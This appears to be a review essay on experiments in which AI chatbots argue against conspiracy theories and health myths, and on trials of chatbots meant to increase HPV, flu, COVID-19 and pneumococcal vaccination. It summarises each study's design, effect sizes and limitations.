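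Most of the tests have used conspiracy theories, which explain events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Some of these theories are also health misinformation, such as the claim that officials are hiding deaths from COVID-19 vaccines.

### The standard experiment

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) introduced a procedure that many later studies have copied. Each participant describes a conspiracy theory they find convincing and the evidence that led them to believe it. A language model condenses this into one sentence, and the participant rates their confidence that it is true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers analyse only participants who give a rating of at least 50.

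The participant then chats with a model that has been given their reasons and rating and told to argue against the belief. After three exchanges, which took about eight minutes on average, the participant rates the same sentence again. A control group chats about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

For example, a participant might write that COVID-19 vaccines must be dangerous because a footballer collapsed during a match. The model could explain how often athletes collapsed before the vaccines existed. A general leaflet on vaccine safety would probably not address collapses among athletes.

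Costello and his colleagues ran two experiments using GPT-4 Turbo with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. People who discussed their theory lost about 20% of their initial belief in it. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended with belief below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19, and 5.8 points among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, has since extended the method to another set of entrenched beliefs.

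The researchers recontacted participants in the first experiment after ten days and two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Even if the 14% who did not reply had returned to their original beliefs, the difference from the control group would still have been 12.7 points. By contrast, the corrections of invented news stories that Prike and colleagues tested lost most of their effect within a week. People may remember an argument better when it concerns something they already cared enough about to explain.

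The chatbot effect sizes, d = 1.15 and 0.79, are not directly comparable with Chan and Albarracín's much smaller figures for ordinary corrections of science myths (0.19 for their original pooled average, and 0.39 in their later reply for the effect of corrections alone). Everyone in the chatbot experiments had to start at 50 or above, so their first ratings varied less than the general public's would, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a larger d. In a later replication, the standard deviation was 15.6 before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Dividing the average fall of 10.9 points by the first figure gives d = 0.70, while dividing it by the average of the two gives 0.54.

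A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims the model made in a sample of the 2024 conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. A few participants named conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments. The model did not significantly reduce belief in those, but there were too few cases to be sure how it would usually respond.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

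The conversations could have worked for reasons besides the evidence. The model was polite, patient and fluent, it wrote at length, and participants may have regarded it as neutral. To test these explanations, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, randomly assigned 1,290 believers to the standard conversation or one of seven variations, each of which changed one feature.

| Version of the experiment | Average fall in belief (points) |
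|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| Model informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Model's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Researchers present the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers warn people that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Rated sentence leaves out the person's own evidence | 13.3 |
| People give their first rating before explaining their evidence | 10.3 |
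| Model persuades without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Two of the variations checked the measurement. The sentence that people rate often includes their own evidence, so someone could concede a detail and lower their rating while still believing the theory. Leaving the evidence out of the sentence did not reduce the effect, which suggests that such concessions don't explain it.

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly weaker. There, the model still said the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about people affected by the events, such as victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

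An earlier draft, *Just the facts*, described this version as having no effect. The current paper reports a fall of 3.8 points, which is larger than chance would easily explain, but the conversation may not have caused all of it. People who give a high rating once tend to give a slightly lower one the next time because answers vary. This experiment had no control group that discussed something else, but in a second experiment in the same paper, belief in such a group fell by 1.4 points.

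The other versions may not all have worked equally well. With about 130 to 160 people in each, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, which is more than half of the standard effect, so politeness or length could matter somewhat. The instruction to avoid evidence removed several things at once, including facts, logic, precise detail and references to sources, so the experiment cannot show which of them people found convincing. The experiment also did not test whether the facts had to be true, and a model can argue fluently for a falsehood.

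The second experiment tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 people. The standard conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points. Another group read a single message that the model wrote in response to their reasons, with no chance to reply, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). A health service that could not offer a conversation might therefore get much of the benefit from a personal written answer.

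### A tailored answer and a list of facts

A written answer may need to address the person's own reasons for believing something. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, compared AI conversations with a fixed list of 15 checked facts. They ran one experiment days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it, and another after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042.

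Discussing the event with a model reduced belief by 7.0 points more than chatting about something else in the Trump experiment, and by 7.5 points more in the Kirk experiment. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than reading the list did, so reading the list reduced belief by only about one point compared with chatting about something else.

This result is discouraging for leaflets, but the list may have been especially weak. The list only reported what was known about a recent event, whereas a good leaflet on the MMR vaccine can explain why the autism claim is wrong and where it came from. No participant in these experiments read the same arguments in both tailored and general form, which would be the cleanest test of tailoring.

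The Trump experiment also suggests that conversations can work by doing more than supplying facts. Almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, so the model relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was still unknown, asked what would count as evidence and recommended reliable sources. Early in an outbreak, an assistant would have to answer rumours in much the same way. It would also need up-to-date information. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.

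### Does it matter who seems to be speaking?

If evidence is the main reason these conversations change beliefs, people should respond similarly whether they think the evidence comes from an AI or a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested this with 955 people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. About half discussed a conspiracy theory, and the rest discussed another belief that most experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone chatted with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert.

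Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims. Neither the label nor giving the model a more human tone made a detectable difference.

The experiment could rule out a large label effect but not a modest one. Its estimate of the difference between the two kinds of belief had a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The label divided the same people into two groups, so if those groups were also similar in size, the margin for the label effect should be about the same. The experiment could easily have missed a two-point difference, which is more than a quarter of the average fall. Some people also doubted the label. In the expert group, 45% later wrote something showing that they thought they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell.

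A more recent study of health beliefs, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), did find a difference, and it favoured humans. The participants were 554 British and American adults who held negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Those in the two treatment groups debated the theory with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI, and the other that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. To make the human identities believable, the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes.

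Belief fell by about 7 points among participants who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. It rose by about 1 point in a control group that discussed the fire service. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds. The researchers had predicted that the AI label would work better, because people might feel less judged by a machine.

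However, the researchers removed 87 people from the human-label group for doubting that they were talking to a human. The roughly 180 who remained may have been more trusting than average. If belief among the 87 had fallen by 7 points, as it did in the AI-label group, the average fall in the full human-label group would have been about 11 points. If it had not changed, the average fall would have been about 9, not much more than with the AI label. The human label probably helped, but perhaps much less than the headline result suggests.

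Ballot and colleagues suggest two other reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. People may be warier of AI when their health is at stake, and public opinion of chatbots may have worsened between the two experiments. In either case, an assistant could use the advantage of seeming human only by deceiving the people it was trying to inform.

### Chatbots and doctors

Boissin and colleagues found no label effect, although there is evidence that a doctor's title makes people trust a message more. The results may differ because the comparisons did. The study of prostate cancer videos compared doctors with patients, whereas Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with an unnamed "expert", and participants may have thought that both knew a lot. Simmonds and colleagues also found that experts had only a small average advantage over ordinary social media users (g = 0.20).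 With a standard deviation of 15 to 20 points, that would be 3 or 4 points on the belief scale, close to the smallest effect the chatbot experiment could reliably detect.

Detailed evidence may also make the source less important. A claim such as "the flag on the Moon had a rod along its top edge" answers an objection regardless of who says it, and people can easily look it up, whereas they can't check a press officer's bare denial. But the label still seemed to matter in the study by Ballot and colleagues, even though participants received the same kind of detailed arguments under both labels. None of the supposed humans had medical qualifications, so expertise cannot explain their advantage. The result fits better with the experiments in which a source's honesty mattered more than its expertise.

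Other findings also suggest that an AI's reputation matters somewhat. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that the effect of the conversation grew by about two points for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI. The effect was still 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust. The researchers did not assign levels of trust, so people who trust AI more may differ in other ways. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment on the model's reputation. People who received the stronger of two treatments were less likely to call the model persuasive (d = −0.31) and trusted AI chatbots slightly less afterwards.

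Whether the source is a doctor or an AI may matter most for whether people start the conversation. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to take part in a study. Outside a study, people may never consult a chatbot or doctor they distrust. Researchers could measure this by inviting people to discuss a health worry with either a doctor or an AI and counting how many accept.

### Tests on health myths

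According to Ballot and colleagues, only about 8% of participants in the 2024 experiments chose a theory about health, and the most popular subject was the assassination of John F. Kennedy. People can change their minds about the assassination without having to reconsider what they have done for their children, which changing a belief about health may require.

In *Tailored Dialogues with Large Language Models to Counter Health Misconceptions*, Zhang, Cheung and Cheng asked 292 British and American adults aged 18 to 40 to choose a health misconception they believed. Half discussed it with Gemini 2.5 Flash over three exchanges, and the other half discussed the ethics of AI in education. In the first group, agreement with the misconception fell by 47% and confidence in it by 37%, both large effects (d above 0.9).

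A 47% fall is more than twice the relative fall in the 2024 study, but the two studies used different measures, so this doesn't show that health myths are easier to correct than conspiracy theories. Participants also chose their own misconceptions, and many people have mistaken ideas about diet or sleep that they would give up easily. The result is good evidence that tailored answers can correct health beliefs in general, but weaker evidence about how they would affect a parent who has worried about vaccines for years. The 7-point fall among opponents of the COVID-19 vaccine is probably a better guide to how that parent would respond.

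In all these experiments, researchers had instructed the model to argue against a belief, which people using ChatGPT at home don't do. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, came closer to everyday use by asking 149 American students to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change, including common myths, with ChatGPT. Agreement with misconceptions about the flu vaccine fell from 2.9 to 2.4 on a seven-point scale (d = −0.56), and attitudes to the vaccine became more favourable.

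The study had no control group, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice. Repeated questioning might also have lowered misconceptions about climate change, but those stayed at 2.2. This is a partial check, though the students had fewer misconceptions about climate change to begin with. They also mostly rejected the flu myths at the start, so the study provides little evidence about convinced believers. Telling students that ChatGPT was more or less credible made no difference to the results.

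ChatGPT explained its answers in every conversation. In 59% of conversations about flu, it told students to check the information elsewhere, often with a doctor or other health professional, and in 39% it cited an official body such as the CDC. Such citations may carry little weight with people who distrust the CDC.

### When someone raises a second myth

Many people see corrections in public arguments between strangers rather than in private chats. In *Parental Perceptions of Dynamic Exchanges of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Misinformation and Corrections*, Tang, Burston and colleagues (2025) studied 1,576 American parents whose children were not fully vaccinated against HPV. Parents saw a mock Reddit discussion in which someone claimed that the vaccine causes multiple sclerosis and other autoimmune diseases, and a reply corrected the claim. Some parents saw the reply posted by an account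 called "AI_checker", while others saw the same words posted by an ordinary user.

Parents who saw the bot's correction held more accurate beliefs than a control group that saw no discussion, but parents who saw the user's correction did not. This was a demanding test because a correction had to undo any harm from reading the myth before it could show a benefit. The result is weak evidence that bots do better than people, since one correction can differ significantly from the control group and the other not, even when the two barely differ from each other. Only 46% to 60% of parents, depending on the group, could later identify who had made the first correction.

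The benefit disappeared when another user replied that children who aren't having sex don't need the vaccine. Parents who saw this second claim had beliefs no more accurate than the control group's, whether the bot repeated its first correction or the bot or a user answered the new claim. A parent in a private chat can also raise one objection after another, but those are the parent's own worries rather than a stranger's. The experiment used prewritten posts, so it did not test whether answering a parent's own worries helps.

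### How far the results apply to other people

Participants may have lowered their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to (a demand effect). Costello, Rabb and colleagues argue that earlier research has found little sign of this in anonymous online studies. Their co-authors' results in *Just the Facts* support them. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made its purpose obvious but did not increase the fall in belief. The model that used no evidence was also plainly trying to persuade, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. Demand effects therefore probably explain no more than a few points of the fall.

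It is harder to know how people who don't take paid surveys would respond. Participants earned money for finishing, yet 32 left the conversations about the Trump shooting early, compared with three who left the unrelated chats. The researchers counted those who left as not having changed their beliefs. Ordinary users can close the window as soon as an assistant disagrees with them, and many entrenched believers are unlikely to choose such a conversation in the first place, according to the 2024 paper.

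Responses also varied widely around the averages. In *Just the Facts*, 1,058 people who had talked with an evidence-based version of the model explained their reactions; 584 had lowered their ratings and 474 had not. If the second group did not change on average, the first group's ratings must have fallen by about 20 points on average. People who changed their minds mostly credited the model's facts and logic, while those who didn't change their minds often complained of thin evidence or bias. Having already heard many arguments against a theory did not reduce the effect, which is encouraging for familiar myths such as the one about MMR and autism. However, the effect was smaller among people who had found those earlier arguments weak.

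One small study found almost no change. *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, a master's thesis (Conway, 2025), had 15 adults discuss claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election with ChatGPT, while another ten discussed the best genre of music. The median change in belief was zero in both groups. Chance could explain that result. If 45% of people do not lower their ratings, as in *Just the Facts*, a group of 15 will include at least eight such people about a third of the time, which is enough to keep the median from falling. Chance is a less convincing explanation for Conway's other finding that most people's answers barely moved. The 2024 experiments, which had a far larger sample, found an average fall of 10.6 points on the same subject. Conway also reports that ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, so the conversations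 may have been worse than those in the 2024 experiments.

### Judging the next claim alone

A conversation that corrects one myth may not help a person recognise the next. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 British and American adults for a month. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether four news items, each with a headline and a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with GPT-4o, judged them again, and finally judged new items without help.

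With the AI's help, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to new items. By the fourth week, their accuracy on items they judged alone after using the AI was 15.3 points lower than in the first session, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before using the AI that day fell by 6.8 points over the same period, a difference that could have been due to chance.

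The study is good evidence that a few such conversations do not teach people to spot fake news, but much weaker evidence that AI makes them worse at it. Everyone used the AI, so there was no comparison group for how accuracy would have changed without it. Participants may have been tired by the end of each session, or bored with the task by the fourth week. The steadier scores at the start of sessions fit tiredness or a short-lived reliance on the AI better than a lasting loss of skill. The fakes were also AI-generated pictures with false captions, and spotting a strange shadow in a picture is a different skill from judging a claim about a vaccine.

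In the 2024 study, belief in other conspiracy theories also fell slightly after people discussed one. Their average belief in 15 common theories dropped by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. Costello, Rabb and colleagues found less consistent results. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had discussed it with the model were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But discussing Kirk's death did not change beliefs about a later mass shooting. People may become a little more sceptical of conspiracy theories in general without getting better at telling true claims from false ones.

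How the assistant talks may affect what people learn. Rani and colleagues found that participants whose conversations included more guiding questions were better at spotting fakes before they used the AI (r = 0.46), while participants who were given the answer immediately were worse (r = −0.31). The researchers examined many features of the conversations, so these correlations could be due to chance, and people who were already better at spotting fakes may have led the model to ask more questions. During the conversations themselves, guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy, though that could also be chance. A clear explanation may help a parent who needs an answer about tomorrow's vaccination more than guiding questions would.

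## AI conversations and decisions to vaccinate

A parent can stop believing that a vaccine is dangerous and still not book an appointment. Some trials of AI therefore measure intentions, bookings or doses, and their results conflict. In China, parents with access to a chatbot were about four times as likely as other parents to book or obtain an HPV vaccination for their daughters. In a trial in the United States, Canada and Britain, chatbots did no better than official written materials, and neither detectably increased uptake.

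### A chatbot for parents in China

*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in 180 classes at ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui Province. The participating girls were mostly aged 12 to 15, and none had received or booked the vaccine. The researchers randomly chose half the classes and gave the parents access to a chatbot for two weeks, sending them the link every four days. The other parents got only the usual local promotion.

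Families in these areas pay for the vaccine themselves. A Chinese version costs about $48 a dose. Parents prefer an imported one that covers more types of the virus, but it costs about $183 a dose and often has a waiting list of six months or longer.

For each question, the chatbot retrieved passages from a database that public health experts had checked, and GPT-4 wrote an answer based on those passages. The database covered rumours about the vaccine as well as prices, clinics and how to book. Parents could choose an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, or a "nurse", which gave warmer ones.

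After two weeks, 92 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group (7.1%) had booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 25 of 1,377 (1.8%) in the control group. The difference was 5.3 percentage points, or about one extra girl booked or vaccinated for every 19 parents. But 75 of the 92 were bookings. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the control group had received a dose, or about one extra girl vaccinated for every 81 parents.

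Bookings are a reasonable outcome to measure when the preferred vaccine has a long waiting list, but families can cancel them. The researchers checked doses against vaccination records but had to rely on parents' reports for bookings. The review *Digital tools to enhance adherence to cervical cancer prevention practices* points out that the result also does not show how many girls completed the course.

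Of the 3,304 parents who joined the trial, 633 (19%) are missing from the analysis because they dropped out or gave answers that the researchers could not match or use. The share was almost the same in both groups. If none of the missing parents booked or obtained a vaccination, the rates become 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the control group, or one extra girl booked or vaccinated for every 23 parents. The missing parents could account for the whole difference only if about 73 of the 324 missing from the control group had booked and none of those missing from the chatbot group had, which is very unlikely.

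### More bookings without more willingness

The chatbot does not seem to have worked by making parents more willing to vaccinate. The share of willing parents fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it. Confidence in the vaccine rose slightly in both groups. Neither change differed significantly between the groups, even though the researchers counted every parent who had booked as "strongly willing", which should have favoured the chatbot.

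Willingness was originally one of the trial's two main outcomes. Hou and colleagues made it a secondary outcome when they learned that they could get vaccination records. They made the change before formal enrolment began, so it is unlikely that they were reacting to a disappointing result, as researchers sometimes do when they demote an outcome.

The chatbot group's average score on ten statements about HPV and the vaccine rose from 6.3 to 7.1, while the control group's barely changed. On the four statements that tested whether parents could recognise rumours, the chatbot group's score rose from 2.5 to 2.7. A gain that small could hardly explain why bookings roughly quadrupled.

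A simpler explanation is that most parents did not need persuading. About 960 parents in the chatbot group were willing to vaccinate at the start but had not booked. At the control group's booking rate, about 24 parents in the chatbot group would have booked, so the chatbot added about 68 bookings, equivalent to about 7% of the parents who were already willing.

Some parents may have needed to talk to a health professional. In the chatbot group, 49.1% of parents said they had consulted one about the vaccine during the two weeks, compared with 17.6% in the control group. Stockdale, reporting on the trial for the German broadcaster DW, described the chatbot as a bridge to health workers. If so, the chatbot may have sent parents to a trusted messenger more than it replaced one.

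By a rough calculation that assumes every booking followed a consultation, these consultations could explain about three-fifths of the extra 68 bookings or doses. In the control group, 242 parents consulted someone and 25 booked or obtained a vaccination, a rate of about 10%. At that rate, about 66 of the 635 parents in the chatbot group who consulted someone would have booked or obtained one, 42 more than expected without the chatbot.

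However, the paper does not report how many of the parents who booked had consulted anyone. Some may have decided first and then called a clinic to book, in which case the decision led to the consultation. Parents also reported their own consultations, and some may have counted a chat with the "nurse" or "expert" as one. Researchers could test the explanation by randomly assigning parents to versions of the chatbot with and without a suggestion to call a clinic.

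Reminders could also explain much of the result. Parents in the chatbot group received a message about the HPV vaccine every four days, and those in the control group did not. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (Steenstra, Patkar and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which text-message reminders typically raised vaccination by 6 to 12 percentage points, which is at least as large as the whole gain in China. However, the Chinese messages reminded parents to use the chatbot rather than to vaccinate, and the two-week period was short.

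Parents typically visited the chatbot once, for about three minutes. Among confirmed users, 9.6% of those who tried the nurse persona booked or obtained a vaccination, compared with 5.2% of those who used only the expert persona. Hou and colleagues conclude that the nurse was more effective, but parents chose which persona to use. The nurse group also included everyone who tried both, and people who explore more of a chatbot may already be keener on the vaccine. A trial would have to assign the personas at random to show that the nurse caused the difference.

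### Chatbots and official leaflets

The trial in China cannot show whether a leaflet would have done as well, because its control group got nothing new. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children were old enough for the HPV vaccine but, as far as the parents knew, had not had it. On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

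A week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One saw no message. Another read 600 to 700 words from their country's health authorities and had to stay on the page for at least three minutes. The other two groups chatted with GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had instructed it to encourage vaccination and given it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated. It wrote in its usual style for one group and kept its replies to three sentences for the other.

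The table shows how much higher each group's intention to vaccinate was than that of parents who saw no message. It uses the fuller results in a manuscript version of *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*. Asterisks mark differences that could be due to chance.

| Gain in intention (0–100 scale) | Official materials | Usual-style chatbot | Short-reply chatbot |
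|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 13.5 (d = 0.53) | 12.1 (d = 0.48) | 8.4 (d = 0.33) |
| After 15 days | 6.1 | 3.3* | 3.8 |
| After 45 days | 5.9 | 3.7* | 3.0* |

The usual-style chatbot and the official materials did about equally well at first, and the short-reply chatbot did significantly worse than the materials. Penn Engineering's news release *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that the effect of reading "actually lasted longer". The evidence for that is weak, because after 45 days the materials did not differ significantly from either chatbot. Only the materials had a statistically significant advantage over no message at that point, but the usual-style chatbot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

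None of the groups reported significantly more vaccinations than the parents who saw no message, but the trial could have missed a worthwhile effect. For the usual-style chatbot, the results after 45 days are consistent with odds of vaccination from 11% lower to more than three times as high. The trial recruited about 324 parents per group, short of the target of 431. With about 220 per group still answering, a gain as large as the one in doses received in China would have meant only about three more vaccinated children.

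A much larger American trial also found no clear advantage for AI over a leaflet. *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports that in October 2025, 7,368 people talked with GPT-4 Turbo about HPV vaccination, read a CDC brochure, or talked with the model about something else. All of them had either unvaccinated children of eligible age or no children yet, and all had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100.

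Compared with the unrelated chat, the conversation about vaccination raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7. The brochure raised them by 8.0 and 5.5 points. The conversation's lead of about two points over the brochure could be due to chance. The conversation more often produced gains of over 30 points, so it may suit some people especially well, but the researchers did not plan that comparison in advance. The trial measured only intentions, and for people without children, those intentions concerned a hypothetical child.

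Sehgal and colleagues mention an earlier American trial in which a GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a CDC brochure did. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

These leaflets did much better than the list of facts about the Trump and Kirk shootings, which barely changed beliefs. Parents' reasons for not vaccinating against HPV may be easier to predict than people's reasons for their beliefs about the shootings. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the reasons parents rated most important included side effects, the view that vaccination is a family decision, and their child not being sexually active. A health agency can answer common worries like these on the same page for everyone, so a personal answer has less to add.

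The experimental conditions also favored the leaflets, since few people who come across a government web page will stay on it for three minutes, and parents who seek out a chatbot may talk for longer than the trial required. However, 72 of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot started the session but left without giving a final rating, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the leaflet. In the larger trial, about as many people dropped out while reading the brochure as during the conversation.

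### AI that uses motivational interviewing

Some researchers have built chatbots that draw out people's own reasons for vaccinating, as clinicians do in motivational interviewing. In *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested one with 177 adults in Hong Kong who had either refused COVID-19 vaccination or accepted it only because a government, school or employer required it. Of the sample, 79% had already had three doses, so most belonged to the second group.

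For five weeks, half of the participants spent about an hour a week on an online lesson and quiz, followed by a conversation with the chatbot. The software interpreted what people typed, but the conversations followed a designed structure. The paper does not describe a large language model. The control group got weekly links to government websites and also took quizzes.

The assistant had no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, the trial's main outcome. Readiness to have a COVID-19 vaccine rose from 2.7 to 4.5 out of 10 in the assistant group, compared with a rise from 2.4 to 3.1 in the control group (d = 0.52), but the difference was no longer significant three months later. Trust in the government's vaccine information rose from 41 to 56 out of 100 in the assistant group and hardly changed in the control group, but this difference had also mostly disappeared by three months. One of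 the lessons covered the government's work during the pandemic, which may explain the rise in trust.

Even the short-term gains warrant caution. Li and colleagues removed the "30% top outliers" from the results, an unusually large share, though they report that another analysis supported their findings. The trial also can't separate the effects of the conversations from those of the lessons and quizzes. In interviews afterwards, one participant called the conversations long and repetitive, and another wanted help making hospital appointments rather than more information.

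GPT-4o used some of the same techniques in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues. Another AI model rated its conversations and found that it shared information well but rarely summarised what parents had said. Parents ended with higher intentions to vaccinate when their conversations contained more evidence, and lower intentions when they contained more listening and personal empathy. The chatbot may have shown more empathy to parents who were already reluctant, so this does not show that listening reduced their intentions.

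Steenstra and colleagues designed a trial to test whether an assistant of this kind increases vaccination. In their app, ClaraEdu, an animated doctor asks parents about their concerns and their own reasons for vaccinating against HPV. Parents choose their replies from a menu. Their children, aged 8 to 12, can talk to a doctor or play a fantasy game about the vaccine. The app also sends the family's questions to the clinic before an appointment, so that staff can answer any that a child may be too shy to ask.

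The researchers planned to recruit 875 parent-child pairs and count vaccinations over 16 months. Five months into the trial, the US National Institutes of Health ended the grant, saying that it did not prioritise research into vaccine hesitancy or ways to increase interest in vaccination. Only 21 pairs had completed the surveys before and after their appointments, and the groups did not differ significantly. Parents who used the app had middling trust in the animated doctor (3.9 out of 7) but were fairly keen to keep using it (5.2), so people may find an assistant useful without trusting it much.

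### Help with arrangements

The largest effects on uptake come from simpler chatbots that help people arrange a vaccination. Wong, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, tested one with 610 adults of Indian, Pakistani and Nepali origin in Hong Kong. The chatbot gave prewritten answers in English, Urdu and Nepali, sent messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks, and explained how to book. People could also ask to speak to a trained research assistant, but only 18 queries were made this way.

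Three months after the programme, 68.0% of people in the chatbot group had received a flu vaccine, compared with 2.0% in the control group. The researchers checked vaccination records, so false reports do not explain the gap.

An effect of 66 percentage points is too large to accept as reported. The researchers randomly assigned six community centres, three to each group, rather than individual people. Six centres can be divided like this in 20 ways, so if their vaccination rates would have differed anyway, the three with the highest rates had a one in 20 chance of all getting the chatbot. The control group's rate was also far below the 15% the researchers had expected. The chatbot may well have helped, but the trial provides a poor estimate of how much.

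The same programme had no significant effect on COVID-19 vaccination, which reached 2.3% in the chatbot group and 0.7% in the control group. People's intention to get the vaccine rose at first. But by then Hong Kong had lifted its pandemic restrictions and recommended further boosters only for priority groups, so people had less reason to act on their intentions.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, provide more reliable evidence. They randomly assigned 374 people in Hong Kong aged 65 or over to two groups. None had been vaccinated against pneumococcal disease, a cause of pneumonia, and the vaccine was free. In the control group, a chatbot sent a standard video once a month, up to four times, of a doctor explaining the vaccine. In the other group, the chatbot first asked whether people planned to get vaccinated. Those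 with no plans saw a video about the risks of the disease, and those considering the vaccine saw one about its safety. Those ready to have it got the details of nearby hospitals and chose when and where to go.

A year after the programme, 29.4% of this group had proof of vaccination, compared with 18.7% of the control group, or about one more person in every nine. Both groups had a chatbot and a doctor on video, so neither can explain the difference. Conversation probably contributed little, because only 70 of the 187 people asked the chatbot a question. The chatbot answered by matching keywords to a list of prepared answers.

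The clearest case of practical help comes from a trial of 249,705 people in Argentina. According to Wong and colleagues, a WhatsApp chatbot that simplified getting a COVID-19 vaccine more than tripled uptake compared with the control group, without trying to address people's doubts. *Stakeholder Experiences With the Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Chatbot*, a study from India, adds that uptake was nearly twice as high with the chatbot as with one-way reminders. Reminders therefore account for part of the gain, but the chatbot's other features seem to have mattered too.

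Few studies of vaccine uptake have used a large language model. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation (SIV-ChatGPT)*, Wang, Tsang and colleagues (2025) found 15 chatbots that promote vaccination, but only one, a Chinese chatbot for parents, used such a model. They then tested a chatbot that used GPT-4o and drew on a database of checked answers about flu vaccination. Of the 45 older adults offered it, 15 got the vaccine within three months, compared with 8 of 55 people in a separate survey. The researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random, and those who agreed to try a flu chatbot may already have been more interested in the vaccine.

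### Why the results differ

The table compares the trials, along with the non-randomised study of flu vaccination.

| Study | Place | Compared with | Contact | Technology | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | China | Usual local promotion | Two weeks' access, typically one three-minute visit | GPT-4 with checked database | HPV vaccine booked or received | 7.1% v. 1.8% |
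| Sehgal and colleagues | US, Canada, UK | Official materials; no message | At least three minutes | GPT-4o | HPV intention and uptake | Intention rose at first, but no more than with materials; no detectable effect on uptake |
| *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* | US | CDC brochure; unrelated chat | One brief conversation | GPT-4 Turbo | HPV intention | 8–10 points above unrelated chat; no clear difference from brochure |
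| Li and colleagues | Hong Kong | Links to government websites | About an hour a week for five weeks | Structured dialogue | COVID-19 vaccine readiness; general hesitancy | Readiness rose briefly; no effect on hesitancy |
| Steenstra and colleagues | US | No app | App use before an appointment | Scripted animated doctor | HPV intention | Too few families to tell |
| Wong and colleagues | Hong Kong | Community centres' usual services | Four weeks, about nine visits | Scripted, with human helpers | Uptake after three months | Flu 68.0% v. 2.0%; COVID-19 2.3% v. 0.7% |
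| Wang and colleagues (pneumococcal) | Hong Kong | Standard videos | Up to four monthly sessions | Scripted, with keyword matching | Uptake after a year | 29.4% v. 18.7% |
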